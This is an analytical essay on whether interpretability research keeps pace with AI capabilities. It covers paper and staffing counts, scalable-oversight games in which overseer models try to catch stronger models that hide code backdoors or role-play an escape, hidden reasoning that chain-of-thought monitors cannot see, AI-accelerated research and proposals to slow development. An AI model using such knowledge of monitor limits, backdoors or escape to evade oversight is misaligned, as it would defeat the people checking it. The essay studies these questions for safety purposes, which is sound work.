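Capability researchers have a way to put different tests on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) jointly estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results connect the tests. The paper uses the scale to measure the speed of progress and detect sudden accelerations, without assuming in advance how capabilities grow. The same statistics could in principle work for interpretability,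 with methods in place of models and planted flaws in place of benchmarks. But some methods would have to be tested on more than one set of planted flaws, and the hidden-objective game, the secret-keeping models and AuditBench have so far had few methods in common.

No published work appears to have measured interpretability's rate of progress directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from November, says that methods for understanding models have lagged behind exponentially improving capabilities. It defines the "interpretability gap" as the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, but gives no unit for measuring that gap. It also proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms, which might eventually provide a unit.

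Researchers inside the field describe rapid progress. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, called the pace of technical innovation "incredible" and said that the number of success stories was rising fast. Amodei pointed out in April 2025 that a year earlier researchers could not trace a network's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it. These accounts don't contradict Barez and colleagues, because a field can move quickly and still fall behind a faster one.

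*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* applied a single measure of interpretability, based on methods from the psychology of perception, to a varied set of image-recognition networks. Networks that were larger or trained on more data were no more interpretable. This suggests that interpretability won't improve just because models do, although the experiment didn't measure progress in the field's tools. The result may not hold for language models.

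### Researchers, money and papers

Research effort is easier to measure than understanding, and counting papers gives a common unit for both subjects. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a LessWrong post, reports the largest recent count. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the main machine learning conferences. The model labelled 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. Interpretability was the largest safety topic, with 657 papers, or 28% of the safety papers and 1.2% of all accepted papers.

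| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety papers as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Safety research is thus growing much faster than machine learning as a whole, at least at these conferences. The count omits workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, which matters a good deal for interpretability because Anthropic self-published both *Scaling Monosemanticity* and *Circuit Tracing*. The classifier also read only titles and abstracts, and it had to sort interpretability and the older field of explainable AI into different categories.

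Narrower counts are also growing quickly. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found 100 papers on mechanistic interpretability at three venues in 2025, 3.7 times as many as the year before, and suggested that there could be 300–500 a year by 2027. The count would then be growing more slowly, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.2 a year. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched the Scopus database for the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024.

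The totals depend heavily on what counts as a safety paper. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organisation, which it says is 21% of the world total. That implies a world total of about 56,000, nearly a hundred times the 585 safety papers that the LessWrong project found for the same years. The growth rate also depends on which countries are counted, since the Observatory reports that American output grew by 66% over the period and Chinese output by 365%.

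Headcounts are an even rougher measure, and the available estimates leave out many academics. About 600 people worked full time at technical AI safety organisations in 2025, perhaps 120 of them at groups that focus on interpretability. The total had been growing by around 21% a year, a rate at which it takes more than three and a half years to double, whereas the number of safety papers at the conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from researchers outside the dedicated organisations. In the LessWrong data, 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 that the project could check in 2026.

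There is little data on funding. Companies don't generally publish what they spend on interpretability, and the conference data show only which funders researchers acknowledge. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, is acknowledged in 120 safety papers, and the next largest philanthropic funder in 10. An acknowledgement could be for a travel grant or for several years' salaries.

Even a perfect count of papers would measure effort rather than results. Growth of 3.7 times a year means that the number of papers doubles about every six months, but this can't be compared directly with METR's four-month doubling time, because a second paper on the same problem may add nothing and one good method can contribute more than many papers. Capability forecasters have scaling laws that relate computing power to performance. Interpretability researchers have something similar for an autoencoder's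 reconstruction error, but not for an auditor's chance of finding a flaw.

### An overseer against a stronger model

A more promising approach is to put both sides into one contest. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which an overseer, the Guard, tries to catch or stop an opponent, the Houdini. They gave every model one rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is *E*_G and the Houdini's is *E*_H, the Guard wins with probability

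*p* = 1 / [1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)].

An overseer with an equal rating wins half the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins 1 time in 11.

They then compared each model's rating in a game with its general ability, for which they used its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected a model's skill to stay flat until it is able enough to play at all, rise in a straight line, and level off once it plays as well as anyone can. On the rising part, a Guard of general ability *g* facing a Houdini that is *Δ* points more able has a rating advantage of

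*E*_G − *E*_H = (*a*_G − *a*_H) + (*m*_G − *m*_H)*g* − *m*_H*Δ*,

where *a* is the starting level in each role and *m* is the slope, meaning how many points of skill each point of general ability buys.

This gives "keeping up" an exact meaning. If both models improve equally, the overseer gains ground when *m*_G is larger than *m*_H and loses ground when it is smaller. In an invented example, the Guard's slope is 0.5, the Houdini's is 1, and the two start evenly matched. After both models gain 200 points of general ability, the Guard is 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time.

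| Game | The overseer's job | As general ability rises | Success against a model 400 points more able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must identify a secret killer among them | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Attackers improve much faster | 10.0% |
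| Wargames | Stop an AI that role-plays an escape | The overseer improves, the AI barely does | 9.4% |

The slopes favour the overseer in three of the four games, but a good slope is of limited use to an overseer that starts far behind, and the success rates are still poor. The 51.7% in Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin.

These rates already assume the best number of steps in a chain of oversight, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed, so two steps that each have a 70% chance of success give a 49% chance overall. Engels and colleagues calculated these rates from their fitted lines and did not run the chains.

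The Backdoor Code result is less worrying than it looks. Stronger attackers won more because more of their sabotaged programs worked. When a backdoor did work, stronger models were no better at hiding it from the overseer. The backdoors were also simpler than real attacks, and in every game the Houdinis misbehaved because they were prompted to.

The experiment's main limitation for this question is that the Guards saw only what the other models wrote or did, so it gives a rate for oversight by behaviour but not for interpretability. Researchers could rerun the games and let the Guard use a probe or an activation oracle on its opponent. If the tool raised only the Guard's starting level, the advantage would be fixed, and stronger opponents would eventually overcome it if their slope was steeper than the Guard's. A steeper slope for the Guard would be much more encouraging, because it would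 mean the tool was becoming more useful as models improved.

Engels and colleagues also suggest a way to bring time into the comparison. If each new round of oversight fails with probability *p*, rounds come at intervals of *τ*, and one failure means permanent loss of control, then the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half is

*t*½ = *τ* × log(½) / log(1 − *p*).

Anthropic's recent launches were 38 days apart on average. With an invented failure rate of 5% per launch, the half-life would be about 17 months. If launches came twice as often, the failure rate would have to fall to about 2.5% to keep the half-life the same. On this measure, interpretability and the other safeguards keep pace if they reduce the failure rate at least as fast as developers shorten the interval. A more capable model could raise the failure rate even if the interval stayed the same. A single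 undetected flaw is not necessarily permanent or catastrophic.

### Reasoning that a model doesn't write down

Another shared outcome is the length of task that a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which Ryan Greenblatt has studied. The procedure resembles METR's, except that the model has to answer immediately. Task length is again measured by how long the work takes a human. The result indicates how much a model could work out without any of it being visible to a person reading its chain of thought. Only methods that examine the model's internals could reveal such reasoning before the model acts on it.

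If this unwritten horizon stayed at a few minutes while the ordinary one grew to weeks, a model would have to write out most of any long, complicated plan, and a monitor might read it. If the unwritten horizon grew just as fast, interpretability would have to cover more and more unwritten reasoning. The measure therefore shows how much work interpretability has to do, but not how much of it the tools can handle. It can also understate that work, because a model's written reasoning may be misleading.

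A model's design limits how many steps of computation it can do in sequence without producing something a person can read. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on a definition from Google DeepMind, which measures this limit by the length of the longest chain of computing steps that doesn't pass through anything readable. In an ordinary language model, a signal can go through the layers only once before the model has to produce a token, so the chain is roughly as long as the network is deep. A design that fed its internal activity back to the start a thousand times before writing anything would have a chain about a thousand times longer.

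Anyone who knows the architecture can calculate this depth without testing the model. Redwood Research wants companies to disclose how much hidden reasoning and communication their designs allow. Depth is only a proxy, because two models with the same depth can differ greatly in how well they use it. It needs to be read alongside a test of what the model can do.

### Scores that rise with capability

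A safety score can improve simply because the models are better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested for this on 26 chat models. Dan Hendrycks, the critic of mechanistic interpretability, was among them. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected the models' results on 12 capability benchmarks and put each benchmark on the same scale.
2. They found the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most, which captured about 71% of the variation, and used it as each model's capability score.
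3. They ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, had a correlation of 81%. That is about as high as the correlation between math scores on the SAT and the ACT, the two American college admission tests. A test of moral knowledge had a correlation of 82%. Other benchmarks had negative correlations. For example, flattery got worse as models became more capable (−67%). The correlation could also depend on the formula used. Two common measures of whether a model's confidence is justified had correlations with accuracy of about 96% and 20%.

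This matters for the oversight games because Debate used TruthfulQA for its main result and QuALITY, a reading test with an 89% correlation with the capability score, for another. A stronger judge may therefore have won more often because it already knew more of the answers, not because it was better at spotting bad arguments. Chatbot Arena, which Engels and colleagues used to measure general ability, had a correlation of only 62% with that score.

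Auditing games raise the same doubt, since a better agent can find more flaws with the same interpretability tool. A correlation with capability isn't a problem if detection really does improve whenever models do, because overseers will then keep pace without special effort, and the source of the improvement hardly matters. The danger is mistaking a test of general ability for a test of detection. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, though their own figures come from models from 2024 and earlier and may have changed. For interpretability, a similar check would be to measure how much a tool improves on the best black-box method when the same auditor uses both.

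### What each method can establish

| Rank | Method | What it can establish | Main gap in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared outcomes | Whether overseers catch stronger models, and whether they are gaining ground | The games test behaviour, not internals |
| 2 | Threshold dates | The chance that interpretability matures first, if the forecasts are right | One person's forecast for interpretability |
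| 3 | Lag on a fixed task | How recent a model a given analysis can reach | No fixed analysis or pass mark |
| 4 | Inputs | Whether more people are working on the problem | No known link between effort and results |
| 5 | Growth rates in separate units | Whether each side is improving by its own measure | No conversion between the units |

Shared outcomes rank first because only they can show that interpretability is good enough for a particular model, however fast interpretability is advancing. Threshold dates answer the question most directly, but the answer is only as good as the forecasts, and changing the capability forecasts alone can move it from 0% to 87%. The lag ranks below both, even though it uses measurements, because it can look reassuringly short for an analysis that no auditor would rely on. This is why interpretability can seem a few months behind by one method and several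 years behind by another.

The missing experiment is a straightforward extension of a yearly rerun of AuditBench. Researchers would also plant the same flaws in each year's new models and use the same auditing agent throughout. Testing newer tools on older models would show how fast interpretability is improving, and testing older tools on newer models would show how fast those tools become less effective as models become more capable. Both rates would then be in percentage points of flaws found.

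## How automated research and deliberate slowing change the comparison

Even if both rates were measured well, they would describe only the years measured. Either could rise, because AI systems now do part of the work of building better AI and part of the work of interpreting it. Anthropic has also begun deliberately slowing its own development, and Amodei wants laws that would slow all AI developers.

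### How much faster AI makes AI research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share was under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and everything else went at its old pace, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. For the pace to double, people would also have to do the remaining 74% about 1.5 times as fast. This fits what METR heard at the company, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that AI has so far sped up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone.

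Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and it plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring by then. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more and found no sustained doubling. In November, after 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR reported that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The podcast host Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR got a figure of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. She also reports that Anthropic has since said in a stock market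 filing that it has crossed its threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they have different baselines. METR compares Anthropic with its own past, whatever caused the change. The August report compares it with an imaginary Anthropic that has no AI to help it. METR's best guess, according to Rodriguez, is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, which makes a rough conversion possible. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI contributed 0.8 of that increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and AI makes research 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. Anthropic could therefore have been moving at twice its old pace while AI multiplied its speed by less than two. (The old pace already included some help from AI, so the true multiple could be higher.)

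Timing probably explains some of the remaining difference. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models finished training in July, August–September and September–October. The August report came too early to reflect all of them.

OpenAI's November data allow a similar calculation. The company asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. The headcount answer implies that a team 40% smaller with agents would match a full team without them. If output is proportional to headcount, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 / 0.6). The same calculation for computing power gives about 1.4. Both estimates are probably too high, since a team that loses 40% of its people usually loses less than 40% of its output, and the trade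 was hypothetical.

Researchers' estimates of their own productivity are far higher. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR took these figures from informal Slack polls and interviews, and it had good reason to be wary of them. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

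Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, instead estimates researchers' productivity gain from their code output. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, researchers may still have to wait for chips to run experiments, so the company's progress could speed up by less than their own work does.

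Toby Ord thinks METR's estimate that progress has doubled in speed is too high, and Rodriguez calls his argument the strongest pushback she has seen. Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and that after allowing for this, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the benchmark scores, which were just the only part of its reasoning that Anthropic left unredacted. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

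According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR's main caveat is that the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives the same caveat for its finding of a general acceleration since 2024. But results on gradable tasks can also understate progress. METR points out that improvement in mathematics test scores has not sped up much, even as AI solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

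With Ord's figure of 1.4, the same conversion gives a multiple of 1.3 from AI. So AI was probably making Anthropic's research between 1.3 and 1.7 times as fast in October 2026. The upper end could easily be too low, because METR would not be surprised if the overall pace had tripled, which would imply a multiple of about 2.1.

### Whether the speed-up can feed itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, METR, July 2026) discusses a model of AI-driven AI research. In a much simpler model, each new generation of AI speeds up research by a factor *a*, but takes *b* times as much research to develop as the last because the easy ideas run out. Each generation then takes *b*/*a* times as long as the one before.

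If *a* is smaller than *b*, progress slows despite the help. If *a* is larger, the intervals between generations shrink. For example, with invented values of 1.5 for *a* and 1.2 for *b*, a first interval of six months would be followed by intervals of 4.8 and 3.8 months, and an unlimited number of generations would fit into 30 months. In practice, a shortage of chips or data, or some other limit, would stop the process long before that.

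METR looked for such limits and found none likely to bind within 12 months, although it changed its mind several times as it received more information. Outsiders can't estimate *a* or *b* because Anthropic redacted the analysis. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap for going faster, but accepted that withholding them makes METR's work harder to check.

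### Automating interpretability

Interpretability researchers already use AI for much of their most repetitive work. If a person took one minute to label each of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest 2024 dictionary, the job would take about 280 working years. A language model can instead read passages in which a feature is active and write the label. To test the label, researchers can give it alone to another model, have that model predict where the feature will be active, and score the predictions against the feature's recorded activity.

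This means labelling takes little work, but a label can predict when a feature is active without describing what the feature does in the network. Anthropic's researchers made many mistakes when they labelled addition features from examples of text. An AI model given the same examples could easily make the same mistakes across millions of features.

Circuit analysis is harder to automate. Software can produce an attribution graph, but people still have to interpret it. A model that could interpret these graphs reliably would remove the main obstacle to tracing long answers.

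Anthropic has also automated whole investigations with its auditing agents. AuditBench predicts that better agents will get more out of the same tools. If so, a more capable model would improve interpretability even if nobody invented a new method.

Only some of this work is interpretability. Labelling features is, but an auditing agent may find a flaw just by talking to the model, and the best tools on AuditBench didn't use the model's internals. It is also unclear how much of the added safety staffing goes to interpretability. OpenAI's researchers spent 77% more documented working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because existing staff moved over from other work, but the company gives no separate figure for interpretability. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety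 projects and is now moving more than 100 others, with the projects covering alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. About 120 people worked at interpretability groups in 2025, so sending all 100 to interpretability would have nearly doubled the field, but they may add little to it because they are spread over four areas.

There appears to be no estimate of how much AI speeds up interpretability that could stand beside METR's estimate for capability.

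### Whether automatic scoring favours capability

There is good reason to expect AI to help capability research more than interpretability. An agent doing research by trial and error needs to learn quickly whether each attempt worked. In capability research, it can use benchmark scores and prediction errors to test many variations and keep the best. One Anthropic researcher told METR that promising directions had come entirely from people being able to "spam 10 ideas at Claude" and see which worked. Interpretability is harder to automate this way because no program can score whether an explanation of a model's reasoning is true.

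OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki similarly thinks AI will help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match the full potential acceleration in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is possible "as soon as 2027" and expects current methods of auditing alignment to get worse.

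For example, an automated researcher told only to improve the reconstruction score of natural language autoencoders might have counted the early runs that produced garbled text as successes. People noticed the garbling because they could read the explanations.

But some interpretability tasks do have automatic scores. AuditBench contains 56 models with planted flaws, and an agent could design a tool, test it on all of them and try again without waiting for a person. The agent might produce a tool that works only on planted flaws, much as a capability researcher can produce a model that does well only on benchmarks. Both the tool and the model would then need a slower check against real cases.

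OpenAI's data also suggest that factors besides automatic scoring matter. Its agents did much worse at writing the code that serves models to users than at monitoring training runs, even though serving code is fairly easy to test by checking that it runs and timing it.

Capability research probably gains more from automation for now, mainly because interpretability tools are harder to check. Agents could produce new tools quickly, but people still have to establish whether a tool would find a natural flaw that a model conceals, and nobody has a large collection of such flaws to test it on.

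### Amodei's three proposals for slowing down

In April 2025 Amodei hoped that chip export controls would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use part of it to work on interpretability. The controls do not slow the leading companies, so the gap between their models and interpretability will shrink only if those companies choose to use the lead to slow down.

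By September 2026, Amodei wanted the leading AI developers to slow down. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models were then so weak that studying their alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers have something to study. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

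His plan had three parts and would let training continue throughout. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as some banking supervisors do. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Democratic governments would also try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

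On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law based on five principles. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI can help build its successors, so that it never does the whole job without people, and would slow progress at the frontier generally. Under the last principle, the authorities would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

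A legal threshold would change the comparison more fundamentally than a delay would. Comparing forecast dates treats the arrival of powerful AI and the maturing of interpretability as separate events, but a threshold would make the first depend on the second. If the law forbids models above a certain capability level until interpretability reaches a certain standard, powerful AI can't legally come first, however slowly interpretability advances. The date of powerful AI would remain uncertain.

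Deliberately slowing AI so that interpretability can keep up works only if somebody can measure both. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a similar proposal eight days before Amodei's, with limits based partly on how well models predict text. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

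Setting a measurable standard is easier for capabilities than for interpretability, though still awkward. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus says prediction scores are a better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. For interpretability, the nearest thing to a measurable standard is the rate at which tools detect planted flaws, but a company could tune its tools to pass that test.

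### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse.

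Much of the work planned for these weeks is on security. Mathur reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and begun to replace outside software with its own. It is also improving training data and practice environments to make models better aligned. Before it adopts any significant new algorithm, it will assess whether it can still monitor the resulting model. That assessment could help interpretability by keeping future models readable, but it won't help researchers understand the models Anthropic already has.

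Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training, during which a model that advances the frontier may not work on future models, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, and compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

A wait matters most when AI models are building their successors quickly. If each model did all the work of building the next, the current 14-day wait would still allow up to 26 generations a year, compared with about ten at the pace of Anthropic's recent launches, which were 38 days apart on average. The current rule would therefore hardly restrain a runaway process. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow four to six generations a year. Waiting has less effect while people and older models do much of the work, since they can continue in the meantime.

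The safety exemption itself gives interpretability a small advantage, because researchers can use the newest model for safety work two weeks before anyone may use it to build the next one.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose a delay of length *d* postpones powerful AI by exactly *d*. Interpretability may slip too, because researchers use strong models both as subjects and as assistants. If *s* is the share of interpretability progress that depends on stronger models, interpretability slips by *s* × *d*, and the gap between the two dates narrows by

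*d* − *sd* = *d*(1 − *s*).

On Amodei's dates, the gap is about 2.3 years if powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027 and the "MRI for AI" in April 2030. The table shows what share of that gap a delay would close.

| Delay | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| One year | 43% | 22% | 4% |
| Two years | 87% | 43% | 9% |

If the MRI arrives in April 2035 instead, six weeks closes less than 2% of the gap even with *s* at zero.

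Nobody has measured *s*. Amodei's point about bacteria implies that it was high in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers now want to explain. It is probably lower today, because researchers have barely begun to explain the models they already have and could keep studying them during a delay. It would rise again if AI came to do most interpretability research, because a delay would then also postpone the models best able to do that research.

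The value of *d* is uncertain too. A six-week delay at Anthropic postpones powerful AI by six weeks only if Anthropic would have built it first and nobody else builds it during the delay. If a rival is equally close, *d* is near zero. The formula also leaves out any extra interpretability work done during the delay. If Anthropic's reassigned staff doubled the pace of interpretability for six weeks, the gap would narrow by up to six more weeks.

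Acceleration could easily outweigh a six-week delay. Suppose powerful AI would have arrived at the end of 2027 at the old pace, 13 months after Amodei's November essay. A company moving twice as fast would get there in six and a half months, and the delay would restore only about a fifth of the time lost.

Interpretability would have to go only 1.2 times as fast, not twice as fast, to compensate. It has about 40 months to go until April 2030, so that speedup would bring it forward by the same six and a half months. To close the gap altogether by maturing by the end of 2027, it would have to go about three times as fast, or about six times as fast if capability research also doubled its pace.

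### Objections to slowing down

Some critics think Amodei's measures are far too small. *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations before the delay, argued that Anthropic had understated both the risks of AI that improves itself and the barriers to controlling it. Christiano has called for a pause. Shlegeris thinks there is about a one in three chance that companies build superintelligence within the next year, and if he is right, a six-week delay can't achieve much.

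Amodei replies that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI's benefits are great. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks may be a substantial sacrifice for Anthropic, but it would close about 5% of the shortest gap for interpretability. He also writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The extra year or two he asked for in September would use up that lead, so he needs either an agreement with China or export controls that widen the lead.

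Others see self-interest. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, quoted in Scientific American, wrote in 2026 that the big companies were joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Investors didn't seem to treat the delay as a disaster. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced it, 11 days after the company raised $81 billion in its flotation, though other news may have moved the price.

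Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his colleagues were not faking their concern. The commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's staff are genuinely worried, but said their worry makes the company's mission hypocritical, because building AI makes it seem acceptable for anybody to do so. Anthropic's motives matter less for METR's finding than for Amodei's proposals, since METR reached its own conclusions and takes no payment for its work.

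Others doubt that slowing can work. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. Despite its support, Google released four frontier Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Embedded evaluators could show whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but they can't force a company to make one.

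Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects to the regulator itself. He argues that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who could shut it down, and that rules designed for companies with large legal teams let those companies shut out newcomers. Amodei's proposal partly addresses the concentration of power by letting licensed outside organisations, as well as government agencies, carry out tests. But the government would issue the licences, and somebody would still have to decide when safety had improved enough for a more capable model to go ahead.
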